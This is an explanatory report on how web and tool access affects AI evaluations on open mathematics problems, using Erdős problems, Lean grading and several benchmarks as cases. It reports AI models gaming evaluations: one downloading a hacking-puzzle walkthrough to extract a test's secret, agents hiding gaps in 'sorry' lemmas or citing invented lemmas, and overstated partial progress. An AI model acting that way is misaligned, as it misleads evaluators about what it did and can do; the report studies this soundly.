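# Looking up answers during AI evaluations, and how limits on web and tool access change results on open problems

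## How a model can come by an answer in a test

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do by giving it problems and scoring its answers, and a benchmark is a fixed set of problems for such a test. Many evaluations now give the model tools, often including web search. A correct answer may then be the model's own work or copied from someone else, and the score is the same either way. The difference matters most with open problems, which are questions with no known published complete solution as of a stated date. People who test models on open problems usually want to know whether AI can do new research, and a copied proof is poor evidence of that.

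One conjecture about whole numbers shows how a model can come by an answer in a test. It concerns Sidon sets, in which no two different pairs of members have the same sum. For example, {1, 2, 4, 8} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Adding two members of {1, 2, 4, 8}, or a member to itself, gives ten different sums. Two of them, 12 and 16, are isolated, meaning that the whole numbers just below and above them (11, 13, 15 and 17) are not sums. The conjecture is that, for any number one chooses, every large enough Sidon set has at least that many isolated sums. It is number 152 on erdosproblems.com, a public list of questions that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular.

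Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the listing, still marked the conjecture as open in December 2025. By April 2026, a proof by an AI system at Google DeepMind was online. Later that year, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave the conjecture to seven models in *OpenFrontiers*. In every successful attempt with web access, the model had first opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the DeepMind proof. It is therefore hard to credit these models with finding the correct proofs they submitted.

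### Deriving, recalling and retrieving

The DeepMind system derived its proof from the statement of the problem and general mathematical knowledge. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues call the argument elementary in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). The system also proved a stronger version, in which the number of isolated sums grows at least in proportion to the square of the set's size, according to *Erdős Problem 152*, a page in Google DeepMind's public collection of formal problem statements.

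A model can also recall an answer from its training. If a solution was in the text it learned from, the model may be able to reproduce it without any tools. It cannot have learned a proof that appeared after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, rely on this for a benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures, none of which had a known proof in August 2026. Among the models tested by late October, the latest published cutoff was June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page of the research group behind the benchmark. When developers had not published a cutoff, Yao and colleagues used the model's release date, a cautious substitute because training cannot include text that appeared after release.

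Retrieving means obtaining the answer during the test from a source that already contains it. A training cutoff does not prevent this, since a model whose training data ends in June can still read an October web page in November. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, and a model with web access could search for those solutions however old its training data was. In a 2025 report on cheating in evaluations, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes answers that a model finds during a test (search-time contamination) from answers in its training data, because a model can look up an answer even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

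Retrieval shows up in the transcript, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines as the complete record of an attempt, including tool calls and intermediate results. Recall involves no tool call, and a memorised proof can look much like one the model has just worked out. Evaluators therefore rule out recall mainly by comparing dates, and rule out retrieval by cutting the internet connection or reading the logs. They usually infer that a model derived an answer by ruling out the other two explanations.

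### The agent and its surroundings

On its own, a language model only produces text, in small pieces called tokens, so it cannot open a web page. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result as more text, which it uses to write its next request. A search tool returns links with short extracts, and a page-fetching tool returns the text behind a link. With code execution, the model can write and run a program, for instance to test a conjecture on the first million cases. A proof checker reports whether a formal proof is valid and, if not, where it fails.

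The simplest agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues built gives the model little more than a proof checker. It starts from a file that states a theorem and has a gap where the proof should be. The model writes an attempt into the gap, the checker tests it, and any error message goes into the model's next turn. If a round ends without a proof, the model adds a comment to the file summarizing the lessons from that round, and the next round starts from that file. This loop solved all nine of the Erdős conjectures that the team's more elaborate system had solved, including number 152, though it cost more on the hard ones.

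A model that can run code can also use it to look up answers if the machine has a network connection. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used the command line to download a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle and extract the secret string that the test required.

The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, enforces the limits and collects the answer. Yao and colleagues used two existing harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Adamczewski and Bloom's harness has no web search, but it offers a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and money is left, and it lets the model delegate parts of the work to further agents. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that the harness for another Epoch AI benchmark of unsolved problems does include web search. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proof writing,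 also provides web search, along with Python and the mathematics package SageMath. Scores on research problems, even from the same organisation, can therefore come from models with quite different access.

Programs that the model writes run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the evaluator's machine. The sandbox often has no network connection. Yao and colleagues start a new one for each attempt, containing the problem's files, a proof checker and some Python libraries. When a test condition permits searching, the harness fetches the pages from outside the sandbox. Adamczewski and Bloom's sandbox is also offline, but it contains the source text of 476,000 mathematics papers, so a model can still consult the literature as it stood in 2022.

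A budget limits the money, time or tokens an attempt may use. Adamczewski and Bloom allow $300 and 72 hours per conjecture, and Yao and colleagues allow three hours. Epoch AI's harness with web search allows one million output tokens. For an agent with a limited budget and a working search tool, searching first is the economical choice, because deriving a research result takes a lot of time and money. Of five models, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled any of the 68 conjectures within the rules. It spent 15 hours and $218 disproving one about infinite graphs. Had a finished disproof been online, opening it would have cost almost nothing.

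### Grading without an answer key

Evaluators grade most tests against a reference answer. An open problem has none, so they need another way to tell a solution from a failed attempt that looks convincing.

The strictest approach is to demand a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. The evaluator writes the conjecture as a theorem and puts the word "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in unfinished work, where the proof should go. The model has to replace it with a proof. Lean's kernel, its small core program, makes the final check that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems already proved (many in Mathlib, a large shared library) and from a few basic axioms. In the benchmark of Adamczewski and Bloom, a model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

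Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts, their agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a helper lemma, which restated the target in a slightly different form and had "sorry" in place of a proof. Other failed attempts relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as established results from the literature. A hurried human reader might accept such a proof, but a final check in Lean rejects any proof that still contains "sorry".

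A submission can also pass the checker without proving the intended theorem, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore run every submission through Comparator, a program that requires the original statement and definitions, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the proof through the kernel from scratch. Yao and colleagues count a problem as solved only if two independent checkers accept the proof.

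Lean checks the theorem as somebody typed it, and no checker can guarantee that this is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, reports 291 corrected mismatches. In Erdős problem 125, the difficulty was the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The DeepMind agent settled the question under one meaning, the statement was then changed to use another, and the agent settled that version as well. A model may also have a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Mathlib lacks a standard result that the argument needs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

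A single example would settle some open problems without a general proof. One Erdős problem is whether three consecutive whole numbers can all be powerful. A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors. For example, 72 is powerful because its prime factors are 2 and 3, and it is divisible by both 4 and 9. If someone found three consecutive powerful numbers, a short program could confirm the result by factoring them. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* collects problems with checkable solutions and supplies a verifier for each, which is a program written to check solutions to that problem. If no valid example exists, no submission can pass. The method also has limited use because most open problems require a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out.

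Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose need a reader to check them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions had never appeared in print or online. Thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They could ask for revisions, as a journal would, and they considered novelty and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. Such verdicts are subjective, and the judging has to be repeated for every new system. A language model can do it for much less, but the grade is then only as reliable as the model. Yao and colleagues did not use a model as a judge.

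None of these methods establishes where a proof came from. The Lean kernel certifies that a proof is correct, and it accepts a proof that a model copied from a public repository just as it accepts one that the model worked out over 15 hours. A correct proof also need not settle anything new. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets*, refuted a conjecture with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} and verified the refutation in Lean, although a published counterexample already existed. Referees who consider novelty may recognise an argument from the literature, but a finished proof does not show them what the model read while producing it. Evidence of origin has to come from the dates, the transcript and the access that the harness allowed.

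Without that evidence, a count of successes is hard to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, discusses a project that screened 700 conjectures listed as open and counted 13 successes. Those 13 include both new solutions and answers that were already in the literature, so 13 in 700 is not a rate of successful proof. A retrieved proof is as good as a derived one, and quicker, for someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model could settle a conjecture that has no existing proof to find. CAISI treats this as a matter of validity, because an evaluation may not be measuring what people think it measures when a model reaches a solution in a way the evaluator did not intend.

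## Solving, retrieving and the cases between

A model solves a problem when it produces a complete, correct answer and works out the deciding step itself, without having read it during the test or memorised it in training. The deciding step is the idea or construction without which the rest of the argument would leave the question open. A model retrieves an answer when it takes it from a source it opened during the test. Recalling an answer from training is therefore neither solving nor retrieving.

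A web page can "contain" the answer to a problem in different ways. It may hold the finished proof, a more general theorem, or just the word "disproved", and it is not obvious which of these a model can read and still be said to have solved the problem.

### Six cases

Erdős problem 152, the conjecture about isolated sums, is a plain case of copying. The published Lean proof contained the deciding step, so a model that found the proof needed at most to adapt the code to the theorem statement and Lean version that Yao and colleagues had specified.

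Suppose instead that the proof existed only in prose and the test required Lean. The model would have to spell out steps that a human author skips and prove any standard result missing from Mathlib, which Adamczewski and Bloom warn may take more effort than the argument itself. That work should earn credit in a test of formalisation, but in a test of finding proofs the result is still retrieval, because the idea came from the source.

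Sometimes the answer to an open problem has already been published in different terms. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5 matched Erdős problem 515, about an integral involving an entire function (one that is smooth across the whole complex plane), to a 1984 paper. That paper deals with a wider class, the subharmonic functions, and never mentions Erdős. Its theorem covers the problem as long as its definition of "subharmonic" allows for points where the entire function is zero, and GPT-5 helped the researchers confirm that it does. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a 1982 theorem about a slightly different question and added an easy deduction that connects the two. This case is harder to classify as solving or retrieving, because the proof depends on the old theorem, but nobody knew the theorem led to a proof until GPT-5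 made the connection. Bubeck and colleagues class both results as literature search, which seems right for problem 515 but seems to give GPT-5 slightly too little credit for 750.

A source can also give away the answer without the proof. In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that infinite graphs of a certain kind exist, however strict one makes a particular condition. GPT-6 Astra proved that none exist once the condition is strict enough. A model working from the original conjecture could have used its whole budget trying to build such a graph, which the word "disproved" on a problem listing would have prevented. Such a hint helps most when a single finite object would settle the question in one direction, as it would for 38 of the 90 unsolved problems that Yao and colleagues collected. A model that learns the answer lies in that direction only has to find the object. Finding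 it still counts as solving the problem under the definition, but the problem is easier than the one the evaluator set. Yao and colleagues rewrote comments that hinted at the answer in 47 problem files. They also give no credit for a bare yes or no, because guessing would score 50%.

Combining published results in a new way counts as solving, even if the model looked up every result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, uses the label "new combination" when the ingredients are established but their combination or application appears new. Such cases are hard to separate from literature search. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, list problem 652 among their agent's new solutions, though they note that it reduces immediately to results already in the literature. Problem 750 sounds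 much like this, but Bubeck and colleagues classed it as literature search. Bringing together ideas from several papers may be a separate skill. In *Gödel Test* (2025), GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs of three new conjectures that each needed a single line of argument, often by staying close to an existing proof. It failed on both conjectures that needed insights from at least two papers. Five problems are a small sample, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

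The hardest case to detect is a proof that was in the model's training data. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how many parity checks an error-correcting code needs if it must avoid a certain family of patterns, one for each clique in a graph with *n* points. After several faulty arguments, GPT-5 proved that at least about *n*/2 checks are necessary, and the two researchers found a construction that matched the bound. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result, with exactly the same proof, nearly three years earlier. Bubeck and colleagues present this as a cautionary tale and conclude that GPT-5 had reproduced the proof without identifying its source, though GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper in a fresh conversation.

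### The counterfactual test

One way to decide unclear cases is to ask whether the model would have succeeded if the source had not existed. Evaluators can approximate this by rerunning the problem without access to the source. On problem 152, seven models made 28 attempts without access to the published proof. In half of the attempts they had no retrieval, and in the other half they could search only material published before 6 January 2026. All 28 attempts failed. With the live web, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, so access to the online proof almost certainly made the difference.

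This conclusion is less certain for any single model, because each made only four of those 28 attempts. Success on hard problems varies from run to run. In additional attempts by Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra proved each of two conjectures in only one of three tries. A model with a one-in-three chance per attempt would fail four times in a row about a fifth of the time. The time limit also matters, because those two proofs took 20 and 41 hours, and Yao and colleagues stopped every attempt after three hours.

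A model may also copy a proof that it could have worked out itself. Three of the problems in Yao and colleagues' test have short solutions found by humans, and these three account for 44 of the 53 successes without access to a published solution. If a capable model opens the relevant preprint when the web is available, it has retrieved the answer, even if it might have solved the problem anyway. A transcript can establish this, because the definitions describe what the model did in one attempt. The counterfactual test is about what the model can do, so only a separate run can provide evidence for it.

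Nobody can rerun GPT-5 with Alon's paper removed from its training. Feng and colleagues faced the same difficulty with three Erdős problems that their agent answered correctly but that turned out to have solutions in the literature. They searched the agent's logs and found no sign that it had taken the solutions directly from those papers. But it could have absorbed them in training or through some intermediate source, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". For one of the three, problem 397, the counterexample was nearly identical to the answer to a 2012 question from the Chinese olympiad selection test, so deleting the research paper from the training data would still leave the olympiad question.

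A sufficiently recent result avoids the difficulty. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, chose a paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper examines how large the steps can be if the function values along the way must trace a convex curve, meaning that each step lowers the function by no more than the one before. With *L* measuring how quickly the function's slope can change, the first version proved that steps up to 1/*L* guarantee such a curve and that steps above 1.75/*L* do not. The second version extended the guarantee to all steps up to 1.75/*L*. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version, and in under 18 minutes it proved the result up to 1.5/*L*. He checked that it had not searched the web, and its proof differed from the one in the second version.

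GPT-5 Pro therefore improved the result without the second version, but it had the first, including the theorem that marked 1.75/*L* as the limit. Unreleased OpenAI models later reached 1.75/*L* from the question alone. Anyone applying the counterfactual test has to specify which source is missing, which is awkward when a proof combines many known results. Hardly any human mathematics would pass if all of them were removed. The "AlphaZero Test" proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak comes close to that extreme. As *From Solvers to Research* describes it, the test requires a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory.

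### How much of the solution already existed

Terence Tao raised the issue in a July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), lists details that reports of AI successes frequently leave out: the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power and "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Tao does not develop that last phrase, but Adamczewski and Bloom read it as a range. At one end, the full solution is in the literature, and hence in the training data, so the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research, though the solution still draws on existing work.

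In a social media post in January 2026, Tao described a related pattern in the Erdős problems. The solutions that AI systems found entirely alone were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and in many cases people later found a very similar result in the literature. More difficult and original solutions involved more human work. That pattern has since weakened. GPT-6 Astra, working without human guidance, disproved a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931.

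A correct solution to an open problem can still contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. They had trouble even comparing proofs by the same model. On a first look, GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 seemed to contain three distinct arguments, but Adamczewski and Bloom call the question of how many are distinct subtle and subjective. Feng and colleagues spent the longest part of their project checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. During that work, their count of new solutions fell from nine to five, and they describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty.

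Some researchers are trying to automate the judgement. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) identifies two problems with the obvious method, which is to call a theorem new if Mathlib lacks it. Trivial statements that nobody bothered to add would count as new, and so would published theorems that nobody has written in Lean. Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, propose measuring how statistically unusual each step of a proof is compared with the mathematics in formal libraries. This should catch some routine proofs that look unfamiliar. But those libraries hold only a tiny share of published mathematics, so a step that is rare in them could still be routine in journals. Novelty assessments by AI have a similar weakness. For some entries in *What the Machine Invented*, the comparison with earlier work relied partly on what the model already knew, with no fresh search.

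### Whether a reasoning test should exclude the web

The argument for excluding the web goes like this:

1. The evaluator wants the score to show that the model can settle questions whose answers nobody has published.
2. A success is evidence of this ability only if a model without the ability would probably have failed.
3. A model without the ability can succeed if it reaches a page that contains the solution.
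4. On the live web, the evaluator cannot be confident that no such page exists.
5. The submitted answer does not reveal whether the model used one.

Therefore, the evaluator should not give the model web access.

There is good evidence that evaluators cannot be confident that an open problem has no published answer. One of the problems that Feng and colleagues' agent answered, number 1089, was already answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had resolved an Erdős problem. A model with a good search tool might find such a remark, which an evaluator could easily miss.

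The premise about the submitted answer is true but leaves out the transcript. An evaluator could allow web access and use the transcript to discard every attempt in which the model opened a solution. But each discarded attempt is missing data, because nobody knows whether the model would have solved the problem without help. The problems that drop out also tend to be those whose solutions are easiest to find.

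Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is broader than it needs to be, because the danger comes only from pages that contain the solution. The rest of the literature could stay available, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom can supply hundreds of thousands of papers offline and still test whether a model can discover a solution.

The main objection to a ban is that mathematicians look things up all the time, so a test without the web measures a skill that nobody uses in isolation. Finding the right paper can also be hard. A standard search would probably have missed the 1984 paper behind problem 515, because the paper used different vocabulary and the problem's key feature is a formula. Scientific American calls language models "unrivaled" at searching and synthesising the mathematical literature, and Tao used AI for the literature search in his own essay. *Mathematical Discovery in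 the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, argues that once someone has proved and responsibly verified a theorem, the theorem's main value should not depend on whether the route involved pencil and paper, colleagues or a computer search.

A benchmark score is about the model, so it matters whether the model found a proof or looked it up, even if it is reasonable to ignore this when judging the theorem itself. Mathematicians who look up a proof cite it and do not claim to have found it. A benchmark that gives equal credit for copied and original proofs does not make this distinction.

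Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by stating what the score should show. To test whether a model can find existing answers, the evaluator has to allow web access, and opening a published proof is the right behaviour. This is also a real test, since no model in Yao and colleagues' study submitted proofs for all 40 solved problems, even with the live web. To test whether a model can adapt known work, the evaluator can supply the source and change the task, as Bubeck did with the first version of the gradient-descent paper. The evaluator needs to keep solutions out of reach only when testing whether a model can discover something, and even then can leave background literature available. The 11 successes on problem 152 are good evidence that models can find a proof, weak evidence that they can adapt one, and no evidence that they can discover one.

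### Searching to confirm a remembered answer

Web access can also make a model look better at searching than it is. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are supposed to require persistent browsing. Without tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four tries. With search it reached 73%, so it could get more than half of that score without searching. The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared, using a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. For every model they analysed, more than half of the queries were based on something the model had produced in its own reasoning and not yet found in a document, which means the models were often checking a guess.

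The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that models should not be able to answer from memory. Each depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from six regularly updated sources covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. The team left out widely reported events and facts that might soon change, such as box-office totals. Reviewers rejected a question if they could replace all its recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

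Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on them, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract describes the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in its table of scores the drop ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0 and averages about 29. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but beat five of the other models on the new questions.

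To check whether the drop came from harder questions, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not helped write them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The models therefore most likely scored lower because memory helped them less on the new questions. Their search service and page reader may also have contributed, if these tools handle recent, obscure pages less well than a person with a browser does.

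In another experiment relevant to the counterfactual test, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer from the fixed collection but left the search tool running. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with the search tool but no supporting documents, again counting a question as correct if one of four tries succeeded. Every model did worse with the search tool. The remaining documents included misleading near-matches, which apparently led the models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer without tools. An evaluator who deletes the source but leaves the search tool on may therefore conclude that a model needed the source to succeed, when it would have done better with no search tool.

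## What it means for a problem to be listed as open

Evaluators often choose open problems for testing models from a problem listing, a public page or database that states problems and records whether each is open or solved. A model with web access can usually read the same listing. How reliable the "open" label is, and how much the model can learn from the page, depend on who maintains the listing and how.

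### How erdosproblems.com works

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began his list of Erdős problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved and which forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he started with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when he added comment threads. By 17 October 2026 the list had 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that charts the list's history.

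Problem 143, as it stood in December 2025, is a typical entry. It begins with the status, "open", a note that no finite computation can settle the problem, and the $500 that Erdős offered for a solution. Next is the statement of the problem, which is whether an infinite set of numbers greater than 1 must be sparse, in either of two precise senses, if every whole-number multiple of each member is at least 1 away from every other member. Below this, Bloom summarises what is known, with references and links to related problems. Other fields show whether someone has written the statement in Lean and whether any users are working on the problem.

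Bloom also has to decide what the problem is, since Erdős sometimes stated his questions ambiguously. In the game in Problem 872, two players take turns choosing numbers, and Bloom notes that Erdős did not specify who goes first, which may change the answer.

The site asks anyone who finds a relevant paper to report it in a comment. Bloom or another contributor then updates the problem's status in a community database, which supplies the label shown on the site. Bloom himself decides whether the problem appears in red (open) or green (solved). The label and color usually agree, but some labels fall between open and solved. A "falsifiable" problem is open but could be disproved by a finite counterexample, and a "decidable" one is settled except for a finite computation, which may be far too long to carry out. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a chat thread among people who write such problems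 in Lean, Huschenbeth (2026) asked which labels should count as open. Bloom replied that for many problems it is "somewhat of a matter of taste" when they count as solved.

The date of a label also matters. The database recorded when a problem's status last changed but not when its wording did. Tao, Lee and Bloom (2025) discussed this in an earlier chat, and Bloom added a last-edited date to the site. A problem may also still be listed as open when a formal proof of it is already online, because a Lean solution may appear in the database before anyone updates the status.

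### What the label means

Open entries on Bloom's site carry a disclaimer that the status reflects his current belief, that there may be literature he does not know about, and that readers should do their own search before putting significant effort into the problem. Bubeck and colleagues' rule of thumb is that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

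This is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody has solved the problem. As a graduate student, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and told other students it was beautiful. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify the problem.

Solutions can be overlooked in many ways. Erdős and two colleagues posed problem 1043 in 1958, along with 15 other problems. Pommerenke solved it in 1961, but he gave the solution in a brief remark between two theorems, and a published review of his paper left it out. Most of the work was in an earlier paper he wrote in German. A solution can even predate the problem. Alexeev and Mixon refuted the conjecture in problem 707 on Bloom's list using Lean, but Feng and colleagues note that an example in a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall had disproved it decades before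 Erdős posed it.

A change from open to solved may therefore mean only that someone has found an old paper. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine reports that people had solved some of them years earlier.

### Ten published solutions in October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney, then at Columbia University, was browsing the list when he found problem 339. It concerns any set of whole numbers for which every large enough number is a sum of at most *r* members. The square numbers are an example with *r* = 4. The question is whether the numbers that are sums of exactly *r* different members always make up a share of all whole numbers that does not shrink to zero.

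Sawhney told a reporter for Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026) that he thought the problem looked too approachable to still be open. In similar cases he had searched Google until he found a solution. This time he gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. A person would have had a harder time finding it, because the problem comes from a 100-page paper that contains many others and has roughly 700 citations. Users of Bloom's site had already discussed the problem without finding the solution. According to primereboot.pages.dev's *Problem #339*, an unofficial copy of the updated entry, the answer is yes, and Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne proved it.

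Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they ran GPT-5 on every problem listed as open. For each one, they gave the model a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They found published solutions to ten problems, including 339, though for problem 883 the solution covered only the second of two parts. They also found notable partial results on ten others. The references were generally accurate, and Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct one, although it sometimes overstated partial progress.

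The first announcements were careful. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that one post on X said GPT-5 had dealt with problem 339 by realising it had been solved 20 years earlier, and that Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder explained that, to many readers, it sounded as though GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

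Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and that GPT-5 had found papers he was unaware of. Weil deleted the post, which was also wrong about the history, since Pommerenke had solved problem 1043 within about three years of the problem's publication.

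Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to search for published solutions, and it gave them references. Weil made the false claim of originality. Some of the criticism therefore overstated what the model had done wrong. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

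The finds were still useful to mathematicians, who otherwise risk working on a problem that somebody solved long ago. Searching the literature usually means following long chains of references or guessing the right search phrase, whereas Sawhney and Sellke could give GPT-5 the problem itself. The model also translated and explained Pommerenke's German proofs so that they could check them. Sellke was working for OpenAI and Sawhney later joined the company, so neither was a neutral judge. However, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that it is a mistake to call such a model "just a search engine", because one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. By early 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mostly through literature search.

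Bloom, Tao and others also began to post on the site when GPT-5 or another model could not find a solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "soft certificate" that the literature is unlikely to contain one. But these searches can miss published solutions. In December, another AI system found published solutions to five more problems that the site still listed as open, and GPT-5 had apparently missed at least some of them in October.

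### The Aletheia study

That system was Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Feng and colleagues ran it from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks arguments in ordinary language, and this left 212 answers as possibly correct. The team's mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to mark and judged 137 of the other 200 to be fundamentally flawed. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. That left 13, which the revised version of the paper, from February 2026, divides as follows:

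| What Aletheia did | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Found the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Found the first known solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| Produced a solution that people later found in existing work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Located a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

Four of the 13 solutions were therefore new, as far as the team could tell. Counting only those four lowers the success rate on the 700 problems from 1.9% to 0.6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They do not think any of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

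The paper first reported five new solutions, but the number dropped to four because of problem 935. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site, noticed that the part Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in problem 367. He had posted the same construction in the thread for problem 367 on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before the run. The logs contain no visit to that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. Aletheia therefore seems to have derived the argument itself, which the team rates as a graduate student exercise. But an evaluator who checks only a problem's own page can miss a solution posted in another problem's thread.

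At least nine of the 700 problems, or just over 1%, thus already had a full or partial solution, and Aletheia could have missed others. Those nine were among the 13 problems it answered correctly. The "open" label may therefore be accurate for most problems on the list but wrong for most of those that a model appears to solve.

Problem 333, for example, was still listed as open in December 2025, although Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. On Christmas Day, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a solution that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out the 1977 paper. Aletheia had found the earlier solution that month, but Feng and colleagues were holding back their results until they had checked them all.

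Even a solution that looks clearly new may not be the first. When GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve Erdős problem 281, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open mathematical problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The literature turned out to contain an earlier solution, though the model's proof was different.

A listing may also fail to convey the intended question. Most of the 50 answers to unintended questions arose because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, so it confused different valid meanings of technical terms. In other cases the listed statement was wrong. Bloom had copied problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own question there. A problem can therefore be open as Erdős meant it while the listed version has an easy or already published answer.

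### How the OpenFrontiers corpus records status

Larger collections inherit these uncertainties from their sources. Yao and colleagues took some of their test problems from the OpenFrontiers corpus, a database they had built with 12,151 records from 62 collections. About 93% of the records are in mathematics. In the snapshot of 10 October 2026, 50.7% were labelled open and 46.0% "unassessed", meaning their status was uncertain. Another 2.9% were partially solved, and the remaining 44 records were solved, disputed or withdrawn.

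Most of the unassessed records come from problem lists that the American Institute of Mathematics collected at workshops. Such a list records the questions participants raised at the time, but not whether they are still open. Yao and colleagues could have labelled the unassessed records open by default, which would have nearly doubled the number of open problems in the corpus.

The open label also records only what the source claimed on a stated date. Yao and colleagues did not check whether the claim was true. All but one of the 634 records from Bloom's site are labelled open, based only on Bloom's own entries. The corpus also keeps duplicates, so the same question may appear twice with different labels. This policy avoids making unchecked claims, but it leaves the literature search to the corpus's users.

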